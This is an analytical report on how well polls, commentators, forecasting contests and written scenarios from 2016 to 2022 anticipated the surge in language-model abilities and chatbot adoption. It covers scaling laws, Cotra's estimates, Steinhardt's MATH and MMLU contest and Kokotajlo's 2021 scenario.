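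The respondents' answers varied sensibly with the question. They thought harm from AI much less likely than natural disasters (45% against 69%), and their average estimate of the likelihood of machine intelligence rose from 54% within ten years to 80% within fifty. But that rise doesn't show any knowledge of AI, because anyone can see that more can happen in fifty years than in ten.

Respondents' answers about jobs also suggest that they had not thought the forecast through. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, and randomly varied the period. The share who disagreed was 53% for ten years and 54% for fifty. People who thought machines likely to surpass workers at nearly everything within fifty years might be expected to worry more about the longer period. Zhang and Dafoe found the result puzzling and suggested that people expected an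 early shock, after which institutions would adapt. It is at least as likely that many respondents did not connect the two questions.

It is also hard to know what people imagined when they read about intelligent machines. When Zhang and Dafoe asked people which products use AI, 63% chose virtual assistants such as Siri, but only 29% chose Google Translate. In 2021 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, found that 18% of respondents believed sentient AI already existed. Someone who believes this may well give an early date for human-level AI, but that answer would hardly show foresight about language models.

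The 195 respondents with computing or engineering degrees offer a partial check on whether the public's early dates came simply from not understanding the technology. If they did, these respondents' answers should have been much closer to the researchers', but they were only slightly closer. Their average chance for 2028 was 48%, against 55% for everyone else, and their median for 2038 was 70%, the same as everyone else's. The median researcher in 2016 had given AI only a 10% chance of being able to do all tasks within twenty years, though by the stricter definition.

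The difference was larger for 2068, with a median of 73% among the graduates and 88% among everyone else. Technical training seems to have made people somewhat more cautious, as education in general did in Pew's polls. But many engineers know little about AI, and the graduates chose from the same seven bands as everyone else, so their agreement with the public doesn't show that the public was right. Given the answers about disasters as well, it is more likely that both groups were drawn to a middle option than that they shared an insight.

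### AI in daily life

Some pollsters asked about the effects of AI, which is more relevant to what happened after ChatGPT's release than asking when human-level AI would arrive. In 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University surveyed 3,297 Americans by post, and 76% said that AI would "fundamentally change the way people work and live" within ten years. According to AI Impacts, 79% thought AI was already having a positive effect on life, so respondents may have been expecting more of what they already had, such as navigation apps and film recommendations.

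The last large poll before the surge has the same problem. The polling company Ipsos surveyed about 19,000 adults (its press release gives both 19,504 and 19,054) in 28 countries for the World Economic Forum between 19 November and 3 December 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022) reports that 60% expected products and services using AI to change their daily life profoundly in the next three to five years.

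That forecast, with a deadline between late 2024 and late 2026, sounds good, but for many respondents it may have meant only that an existing trend would continue. Before any of the products covered in this report had reached a mass audience, 49% said that AI had already profoundly changed their daily life in the previous three to five years. The two figures imply that at least 11% expected a profound change they had not yet felt. The true share could be higher, because some people who had already noticed a change may not have expected another.

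The 60% is also an average of country results, which Ipsos did not weight by population. In China and Saudi Arabia, 80% expected a profound change, although the samples there were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. People most often expected AI to change education and learning (35%), but the published results don't show what kind of change they had in mind.

In the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Canada, fewer than half of respondents expected AI to change their daily life profoundly by the end of 2026. The American result fits poorly with the 2018 survey, in which Americans saw an even chance that machines would surpass people at almost all economically relevant work by 2026.

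## What technology commentators expected, 2016 to autumn 2022

In spring 2016, Microsoft and Facebook told software developers that chatbots were about to become a major way of using computers. The bots that followed were so poor that within two years the idea looked like a fad. From 2020, a few writers argued that language models would become far more capable simply by growing larger. They were largely right, but hardly any commentator expected a general-purpose chatbot to bring the new abilities to the public.

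### The chatbot boom of 2016

Expectations were already high in 2015, when The Guardian reported that Google would soon have software that could reason, chat naturally and even flirt. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, recalls the report in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine Nautilus.

On 30 March 2016 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told a developers' conference that bots would be the new apps. Two weeks later Facebook opened Messenger, its chat service with about 900 million users, to bots built by other companies. Mark Zuckerberg said people should be able to message a business the way they message a friend. That October the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2020 the average person would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse.

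Chatbots had begun to run into trouble even before Nadella's speech. A week earlier Microsoft had released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and withdrawn it within a day after users got it to post racist messages. In February 2017 the news site The Information reported that Facebook's bots failed on about 70% of requests unless a person stepped in. Facebook closed M, its own Messenger assistant, in January 2018, having offered the full version only to a small group of people in California. Gartner's prediction about conversations with bots and spouses in 2020 was plainly wrong, although nobody counted those conversations.

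Most of these bots matched a user's words against a list of prepared requests, so they couldn't handle unexpected phrasing. Their failure was good evidence about the software of 2016, but it showed little about whether people wanted to talk to a computer, because hardly anyone had tried one that could hold a conversation. Still, an investor in 2021 could conclude that the public wasn't interested, because a product that had reached 900 million people's phones had flopped.

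### The scaling law

The best reason to expect better software came from OpenAI in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how well models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion predicted text outside their training data.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its error, or loss, on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and one that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Researchers average the loss over a large sample of text.

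When nothing except a model's size holds it back, Kaplan and his colleagues found that

L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and Nc is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, so the error falls by about 5%. The next doubling takes 5% off what is left. A model ten times as large has a loss about 16% lower, and halving the loss takes a model roughly 9,000 times as large. The law for computing power has the same form with an exponent of 0.050, so halving the loss that way takes about a million times as much computing.

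These are steeply diminishing returns, but the result encouraged OpenAI because the improvement was so regular. The curve showed no sign of flattening in the range Kaplan and his colleagues tested, and the model's exact shape hardly mattered. A company with enough money could therefore buy a predictable reduction in error without waiting for a new idea. Kaplan and his colleagues also advised spending most of any extra computing power on larger models and relatively little on more text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that advice led to models as large as GPT-3. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the advice had left such models with too little training text.

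Kaplan and his colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory of why the law held. They knew it had to break down eventually, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks, and warned that a smooth curve might hide sudden changes in ability. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which tries to project the test scores of models larger than GPT-3, likewise starts by cautioning that the scaling laws don't directly predict such scores.

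### From a curve to a forecast

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as the biggest model in Kaplan's experiments, and its loss was about what the trend implied. The independent writer Gwern Branwen had expected improvement to slow by that scale. He changed his mind in 2020, and his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* became the best-known argument for scaling.

He started from what a model must learn in order to predict text one character at a time. Loss can also be measured in bits per character, and guessing at random gives a loss of 8. Learning that "e" is more common than "z" lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. The loss for people is around 0.7 bits.

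The remaining errors are rare and hard to remove. Knowing that someone called Janelle is probably "she" reduces the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that a character died ten sentences ago, or that ice cream put in a freezer doesn't melt, reduces it even less. A model that predicted text as well as a person would have to get all of this right, and Gwern asked how anyone could then say that it didn't understand.

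Gwern argued that the loss would keep falling as models grew, that only knowledge and reasoning could remove the remaining errors, and that larger models would therefore learn to reason. GPT-3 was good evidence for the first claim, and the second is plausible. The third doesn't follow from them, because a model could lower its loss for a long time by memorising more facts, and its makers could run out of text or money before it learned to reason. Gwern raised these doubts himself. He wrote that the argument had always felt to him like a magic trick, and that he was persuaded when he saw GPT-3 pick up new tasks from a few examples.

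He also tried to quantify the next step, but mixed up the units. He gave GPT-2's loss as 3.3 and GPT-3's as 1.73, and concluded that the loss had halved. The first figure is in bits and the second is in nats, the unit that −ln p produces. GPT-2's loss was 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by only about a quarter. The table gives the corrected figures and the probability that a model with each loss typically gives to the right next token.

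| Model | Loss in nats | Typical probability for the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2.30 | 10% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.73 | 18% |
| A successor with 1,000 times GPT-3's computing power | 1.24 | 29% |

With the units corrected, Gwern's case looks somewhat stronger. A fall of 25% had separated GPT-2 from GPT-3, and the curve implied that a rich company could achieve a further fall of 28%. Anyone impressed by the first step had reason to expect a second of similar size. However, the projection extended to several hundred times the amount of computing at which Kaplan and his colleagues expected their law to fail. Gwern also answered "I don't know" when he asked himself what abilities such a model would gain, and "Not that I know of" when he asked whether anyone else knew.

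The scaling argument was a good reason to expect large gains in AI ability during the 2020s, but it included no dates or list of tasks. Gwern also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race between laboratories. By the time of his May 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3.

That follow-up did contain forecasts for the next two years. Gwern expected $10 million training runs to become ordinary and AI to master video next, with perhaps a sudden advance in mathematics. He also expected the biggest companies to be "too terrified of PR" to let the public use their best models directly. The models would work behind the scenes, for instance on search results, while start-ups produced the striking applications. His forecast about start-ups was fairly good, since OpenAI was much smaller than Google. But Gwern, one of the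 people who took scaling most seriously, later labelled his forecast about the big companies his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT's popularity panicked them into releasing chatbots of their own.

### What the sceptics criticised and what they predicted

MIT Technology Review's headline in July 2020 was *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. A month later the magazine published a longer attack, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), which described tests run by a colleague because OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access. In one test, the prompt described a person who accidentally adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with a stained suit go to court in a bathing suit.

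GPT-3 got the juice question right when the prompt explained the task at length and offered a choice between "dangerous" and "safe". Marcus and his co-author, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, replied that this was no help to a user who can't know in advance which wording will work. Their criticism was fair, and it still applied to ChatGPT. But someone who expected ChatGPT could have agreed with nearly all they wrote, because they were criticising an existing model and said little about the future beyond doubting that GPT-3 was an important step towards general AI and saying that commercial uses "may emerge".

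*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which Marcus published on 10 March 2022, came closer to a forecast. Deep learning is the training of large neural networks, the method behind every system discussed here. Marcus had reason to distrust its advocates. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists and that deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 it had not replaced any radiologists.

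He made two general objections to the scaling argument: that predicting the next word is not the same as understanding, and that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding. Kaplan and his colleagues had already admitted the second point, and it remains sound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

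Marcus then went further, writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and citing research in which larger models had improved little at reasoning, common sense and truthfulness. He hedged with "may" and "perhaps" and gave no date, but his claim was about the near future, and it held up poorly. Within four months Google had introduced PaLM and then Minerva, which made a large gain on MATH. Minerva had extra training on scientific text, so Marcus could fairly say that size alone had not produced the gain. Even so, a reader who believed his title in March would have been surprised by most of what followed that year.

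His next forecast was much more precise. On 31 May 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected human-level AI by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*, offered him a $100,000 bet. He named five things AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- follow a film and explain its characters and their motives
- do the same reliably for a novel
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
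- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Marcus would lose the bet if AI managed at least three of the tasks he named. Fortune (2022) covered his offer to Musk, and other people soon added money that raised the stake to $500,000, but a week later Musk had still not replied. Marcus deserves credit for naming tasks and a date. However, the bet doesn't show whether he anticipated the surge, because someone who foresaw ChatGPT exactly could still have taken his side.

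Marcus has defended the March essay ever since. Writing in Fortune (2025), he recalled that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had publicly mocked it. In March 2024 he went through it line by line in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and marked almost every claim "still true" or pending. He acknowledged "insanely fast consumer adoption" but said the essay had been about obstacles to general intelligence. He said he would only update the examples and slightly soften the title. About a year later he said he had written it "too soon", meaning that the world had not been ready for it.

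In the later *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, he described his target as the belief that scaling alone would produce general intelligence. That is a reasonable summary of half the earlier essay, and it fits with ChatGPT's need for training on human feedback as well as size. But the essay also suggested that the gains were already drying up, which is the claim relevant to whether he anticipated the 2022 surge.

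In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he gave that title to Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic. He credited the large block of hand-written if–then rules in its software, not scaling. Those rules are weak evidence for his view, because code wrapped around a model doesn't show where the model's own programming skill came from. His most recent case, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), is mostly about missing profits and unreliable output.

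*Larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, made a clearer prediction. It said that people would make "wonderful new things" with bigger models, but that the models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. Their text would sound more like abstract reasoning but achieve little. The prediction about new things was an excellent forecast of 2023, but the one about the models' abilities has failed, given that AI had proved dozens of theorems by the middle of 2026.

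In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors objected to the energy that large models use, the prejudices in text scraped from the internet and the habit of treating fluent output as a sign of understanding. They argued that a language model strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. They recommended smaller, well-documented collections of training text.

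"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" made no forecast of test scores or users, so the surge did not prove it wrong. It did warn that people read meaning into fluent text whether or not anyone meant it, and that this would make machine-written falsehoods persuasive. That warning predicted the problems with chatbots better than the enthusiasts did. The surge did not change the views of Emily Bender and her co-authors. In March 2023 they responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development by arguing that regulation should address harms that were already happening. In 2025 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book attacking the industry's claims.

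### Predictions with dates

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded it every year since. Many of them say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they are wrong only if it happens sooner. One prediction concerned a conversational agent that could keep track of a long exchange without falling into obvious patterns. Brooks expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and products in 2025.

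ChatGPT appeared a month before the first of those dates. It may not have met his standard, because it could process only a few thousand words at a time and its prose was easy to recognise as AI-written. Still, his forecast, made nearly five years ahead, came closer than almost anyone else's to the right date for a good chatbot, even though he was known for criticising AI hype. He also expected a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. He later decided that language models were it, which was generous because they are a form of deep learning.

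Sam Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything*, from March 2021, is mainly a proposal to tax companies and land, but Altman also predicted in it that within five years computer programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Chatbots were doing both by 2023. Marcus objected in his 2024 report card that no reliable version of either existed, but Altman had not promised reliability. On the plain meaning of his words, the prediction came true about three years early, though "can think" is too vague to score. Altman ran the company building the programs, so he had both inside knowledge and a reason to promote them.

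In October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, Gartner put generative AI on its list of twelve technology trends for 2022. It predicted that generative AI would account for 10% of all data produced by 2025, up from less than 1%, but nobody measures that share, so the prediction can't be checked. The list also included "data fabric", "total experience" and "cybersecurity mesh". Its inclusion of generative AI is weak evidence of foresight, because a firm that names a dozen trends every year will sometimes be right by chance.

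The venture capital firm Sequoia made a firmer prediction in *Generative AI: A Creative New World*, published on 19 September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT. The essay said the technology could create trillions of dollars of economic value. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion were already public, so the essay showed little foresight about what the models could do, though it showed some about their commercial appeal, given the investment boom of 2023. It discussed copywriting, coding, design and games, but did not single out a general chatbot as the likely hit.

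Sequoia also predicted that AI would write final drafts better than the average person by about 2025 and better than professionals by about 2030. As an investor, it had a strong incentive to exaggerate the pace of progress, but a year later it admitted that its timetable had been too slow. It had expected code as good as an intern's and natural-sounding speech to take nearly a decade.

The longest series of forecasts comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review published by the investor Nathan Benaich. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. By July 2026 the report had graded 59 predictions from its 2018 to 2024 editions, 31 as right, 8 as partly right and 20 as wrong. The success rate was 53%, counting only predictions that were fully right. It has since fallen to 48%, because only two of the ten predictions from 2025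 were fully right.

The authors acknowledge that they grade their own predictions. They also note that most of these predictions concern unlikely events, so being right about half the time may be quite good. They did not state a probability for each prediction, so nobody can calculate a Brier score to check.

Four of the eight predictions in the October 2021 edition came true. Two of the misses were about the chip industry, and none of the eight concerned machines that write or converse. In the October 2022 edition, five of the nine predictions came true and one was partly right. One of the five was that a technology giant would invest more than $1 billion in a company such as OpenAI, which Microsoft did three months later. Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, so this prediction was less daring than it looks, but it is still the best forecast of the investment boom by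 any of these commentators. Neither edition predicted a chatbot with a mass audience.

### Cotra's estimate

In a draft report of September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the American foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to use the idea behind scaling to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative AI". She meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

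Cotra began with the human brain, which she guessed does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. She then estimated in several ways how much computing it would take to train a machine of similar power. The lowest estimate was based on the roughly 10²⁴ calculations one brain does while growing up, and the highest on the roughly 10⁴¹ that all animal brains have done during evolution. She gave each method a weight, and projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast training methods would improve and how much companies would be willing to spend. This gave an even chance by 2052.

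Because the range is so wide, Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the weights, which were her own judgement. It also can't be checked yet. It is useful here mainly because she revised it in August 2022, four months before ChatGPT. She moved her date for transformative AI to 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%. Part of the change came from lowering the bar, because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. She also cited surprisingly fast progress in some areas and the lack of any clear sign that scaling was failing.

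Cotra's forecast moved twelve years earlier in less than two years, which is a large shift. The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed twice had shown no such clear movement. Cotra had an explicit model and kept checking it against events, and the events of 2020 to 2022 repeatedly led her to move her dates earlier. But her forecast was about the transformation of the whole economy. Unlike Daniel Kokotajlo's year-by-year scenario from August 2021, it did not describe what AI would be doing in 2023.

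## Two forecasts from August 2021: a contest on test scores and a written scenario

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest in which people could win money by predicting AI systems' test scores. The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a research group named the Center on Long-Term Risk, published a story describing what AI would be like in each year up to 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than a year later.

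The contestants badly underestimated how fast language models would improve. Kokotajlo got much of the next three years right, including the arrival of popular chatbots and the hype around them. But he gave few numbers, so grading his scenario takes a lot of judgement.

### How the contest worked

Steinhardt used money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, to run the contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters had until the end of September to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

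Two of the tests were MATH and MMLU, both of which Steinhardt had helped create. In the third, software had to recognise what was happening in short videos. In the fourth, a test of robustness, it had to identify the objects in small photographs subtly altered to fool it.

Each forecaster drew a curve showing how likely they thought each possible score was. Sites like Hypermind usually pay by a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score for yes-or-no questions, so that people can expect to earn the most by entering what they really believe. Forecasters who enter a curve earn more if they put more probability near the actual result, so a narrow curve earns more than a wide one only if it is close to that result. Someone who spread their curve from 5% to 60% on MATH would have earned little if the result had been 13%, but would have beaten nearly everyone if it had been 50%.

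Hypermind offered only $3,000 in prizes for the 2022 predictions, out of $30,000 for the four tests and two questions about computing power. Between 60 and 70 people entered forecasts for each test, so if Hypermind split the money evenly between the six questions, the average reward for a 2022 forecast was about $8.

### What the forecasters had to go on

Planned Obsolescence gives the starting score on MMLU as 44%, which was GPT-3's result, but forecasters could already see a higher one. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) also reports a score of 48.9% for UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that other researchers had trained specifically to answer questions. People recruited online got 34.5%. The 89.8% usually given as the expert level is partly a guess, because Hendrycks and his colleagues used the scores of the top 5% of real exam candidates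 where they knew them and estimated the rest.

The MMLU results also suggested that scores could jump. Three smaller versions of GPT-3, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored about 25%, no better than guessing, while the full model, with 175 billion, did clearly better.

The best score on MATH was 6.9%, and the test's creators, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), had given a reason to expect slow progress. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, they estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% if the existing trend continued. Two of their results are enough to reproduce this estimate. A model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% and one fifteen times as large scored 6.9%, so a tenfold increase in size added about 1.3 percentage points. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% takes about 26 tenfold increases. Nobody could build a model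 that large, so Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that researchers would need better algorithms.

They had also tried having models write out their working before answering, which lowered the models' scores. A forecaster who read the paper carefully in 2021 would have had some reason to dismiss one of the techniques that soon raised scores.

The problems were hard for people too. Hendrycks and his colleagues tested students on them, and one who disliked mathematics got 40%. Two students got 90%, one of whom had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and lost marks only through arithmetic errors.

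### Predictions and results

The forecasters' combined prediction for June 2022 was 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. They expected the MATH score to rise to 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025.

The MATH forecasts seemed too high to Steinhardt. He had expected the test to stay hard for some time, and he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. He still assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong, though he wondered how they had got their numbers. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, made lower predictions than the crowd on every question about the speed of progress, and he thought Steinhardt was deferring to the crowd too much.

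| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Recognising altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The MATH score rose by 43.4 percentage points, while the forecasters had expected 5.8. The MMLU score rose by nearly 19 points from UnifiedQA's score, while they had expected about 8. Later that year, Steinhardt (2022) gave a talk to researchers working on AI and mathematics, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, about what people should and should not conclude from the MATH result.

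If the ranges were well calibrated and the four tests independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time. MATH and MMLU aren't independent, so the two misses are weaker evidence of overconfidence than two independent misses would be. But both scores fell well outside their ranges. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

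The robustness score was 3.8 points below the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI's capabilities were improving faster than its safety. One modest shortfall, inside the forecasters' range, is weak evidence for that, but it does show that the forecasters did not underestimate progress on every test. Their two large errors were on tests of language models, the part of AI that produced the surge.

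### Where the two surprises came from

DeepMind's model Gopher had already scored 60.0% on MMLU when the company published Chinchilla in March 2022. DeepMind had found that large models were being trained on too little text, and it built Chinchilla based on that finding. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla scored 67.6%, though it was much smaller than Gopher. Forecasters had predicted that the top score would be only 63.4% in June 2023, fifteen months later.

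The surprise on MATH came almost entirely from one paper. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. Steinhardt said he had been told the timing was a coincidence. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic.

Models had already improved more than the published scores showed. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, an OpenAI model that was already open to the public, on MATH, and it scored 19.1%. The forecast of 12.7% was therefore too low even for the models available before Minerva, but by much less than the final result suggests.

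The Minerva paper also shows roughly what produced the gain. PaLM, on which Google built Minerva, scored 8.8%, and further training on mathematical text raised this to 33.6%. Lewkowycz and his colleagues then had Minerva attempt each problem 64 times and took its most common answer, which added another 16.7 points. This helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can be the most common even if the model reaches it in only a third of its attempts.

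Model size also mattered, but less than one might expect. The smallest Minerva had about a twentieth as many parameters as GPT-3, yet it scored 14.1% on a single attempt, enough to beat the forecast. The largest had 540 billion parameters, far short of 10³⁵. Hendrycks and his colleagues were broadly correct in saying that progress on MATH would depend on new methods, but they didn't expect those methods to arrive so soon. No one could have predicted the timing by extending the trend in past scores.

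### How good the forecasters were

Planned Obsolescence describes the contestants as superforecasters, which is generous. Lifland believed that anyone could enter, and Steinhardt later said that Hypermind's forecasters didn't seem especially good at questions about AI, or perhaps weren't trying very hard. The pay averaged $8 a forecast, which could explain a lack of effort.

Hypermind's website may also have made the forecasts worse. It limited how wide a curve people could draw, which Lifland complained about when he entered. Another contestant recalled that the site displayed the current score next to the question, and thought this pulled poorly informed forecasters towards low numbers. They were commenting on *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), in which Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts for 2023 and ranked Hypermind's last.

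These problems don't explain the result on MATH. Lifland later gave a 40% chance that a wider curve would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% range. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. He reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* that he finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round despite missing badly on two questions. A forecaster could be far too cautious about MATH and still finish in the top half because nearly all the others were far too cautious about it as well.

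Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. They used different software, which let them draw any curve they liked. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one Minerva reached in 2022, so Minerva's result surprised them too.

After Steinhardt published the results, a reader pointed out an earlier jump of this size. Scores on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must guess the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. The reader thought forecasters should have put the chance of an 80% score on MATH above 5%, because so few people had tried the test at the time of the forecasts. The advice is sensible, but the reader admitted to thinking of it only after the result.

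Steinhardt suspected that the typical AI researcher would have done worse than Hypermind's forecasters. He had expected less progress than they did, but believed he had expected more than most of his colleagues. One person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But this is one professor's impression of his colleagues' views. Planned Obsolescence looked for other researchers' predictions of these scores from 2021 and found none.

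The forecasters had predicted 52% on MATH for June 2025, but three years before that date, Minerva scored within two points of their forecast. By early 2025, the best models scored about 97% on a sample of 500 MATH problems. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that they also scored more than 90% on MMLU, and it introduced a harder test because the old ones no longer separated the best models.

### Kokotajlo's story

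In *What 2026 looks like*, posted on LessWrong on 6 August, Kokotajlo (2021) tried to write the most plausible history of the next five years that he could. He started with 2022, then wrote each later year as if everything he had written so far were true. The table gives his main points about chatbots, money and the models.

| Year | Chatbots and assistants | Hype and money | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
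| 2022 | Chatbots are fun but erratic, and intellectuals find them shallow. People pay for them anyway. Early assistants aren't very useful. | Hype is building. | Huge models trained on images as well as text make GPT-3 obsolete. |
| 2023 | People think assistants and AI companions are just around the corner. | Hype is "insane". Sales repay training costs within about a year. Investors fund many start-ups, though most of their apps don't work yet. | The largest have half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train. |
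| 2024 | Some of the apps start to work. Chatbots gain users more slowly, because most of the people who want one have one. | Hype fades. | Companies improve their existing models and train nothing much bigger. |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. | | Letting models work for longer before answering matters more than size. Training a given model costs a hundredth of what it did in 2020. |
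| 2026 | Assistants finally do serious work. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly. | Hype grows again and the stock market soars, but world economic growth doesn't speed up. | Companies train bigger models for longer, partly on video games. |

Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge from his scenario quickly, because a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a story contains 35 independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about four in a million. He asked anyone who later held the errors against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was equally detailed but more accurate.

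In an interview with Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he explained that he had started from GPT-3 and repeatedly asked what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text well could be trained to hold a conversation as a chatbot. The chatbot could then be trained to write notes to itself while it works through a problem. After that, several copies could divide up a task and check one another's work. He relied mainly on Cotra's projections for falling training costs.

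### How well the story fits the surge

Kokotajlo correctly predicted popular but unreliable chatbots for 2022. For 2023, he predicted extreme hype, a rush of money into start-ups and a public argument about whether the models really understood anything. All of this happened, and no other commentator writing before ChatGPT described the sequence so fully.

ChatGPT was more useful than the chatbots in his story, though. He imagined people in 2022 talking to chatbots mainly for fun, with assistants for practical work remaining a separate product until about 2024. But people soon used ChatGPT for essays and computer code as well as for amusement. He also expected people to pay for chatbots, whereas OpenAI made ChatGPT free to use.

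His story gives no figure for chatbot users before 2026, so it doesn't predict how fast ChatGPT would spread. The day after posting it, he added a note that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users. He had found a projection that the world market, then about $2 billion a year, would grow by 30% annually, and he predicted faster growth. Even so, he didn't forecast growth as fast as that of ChatGPT, which a million people signed up for in five days.

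He was not especially confident either. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, he commented on *What 2026 looks like* that a month earlier he had still felt "mildly bad" about making chatbots so central. The public's reaction to ChatGPT persuaded him that events were following his scenario after all. By then he had seen some of OpenAI's unpublished work, but he said it accounted for only a minor part of the change in his views since 2021.

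### The 2025 grading

In February 2025 another LessWrong user graded the story's claims about 2022, 2023 and 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column corrects a mistake in the original, which gives 8 claims as partly right and 6 as wrong. With the 19 that were right, that makes 33, but the original gives the total as 35.

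Kokotajlo's accuracy fell as he looked further ahead. Of his claims about 2022, 7 of 9 were fully right, compared with 7 of 16 for 2024. For 2022 and 2023, the two years that include the surge, 12 of 19 were right and only 2 were wrong.

The grader also scored each claim from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, using a method from an earlier study of famous futurists. The post gives the average correctness as 1.43, but the counts in the table give 1.34. Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 in the earlier study, though the grader acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

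A single grader spent about an hour on the assessment, relying mostly on intuition and looking things up only when especially unsure. Lifland commented on a draft, which led to several changes, but he did not check every claim. He was also hardly neutral, because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo published two months later.

Many of the claims are also vague. The grader counted "The hype is building" as a prediction about 2022, and it's hard to imagine a year since 2015 in which somebody could not have defended it. Others are much more specific. The grader was most impressed by three of them:

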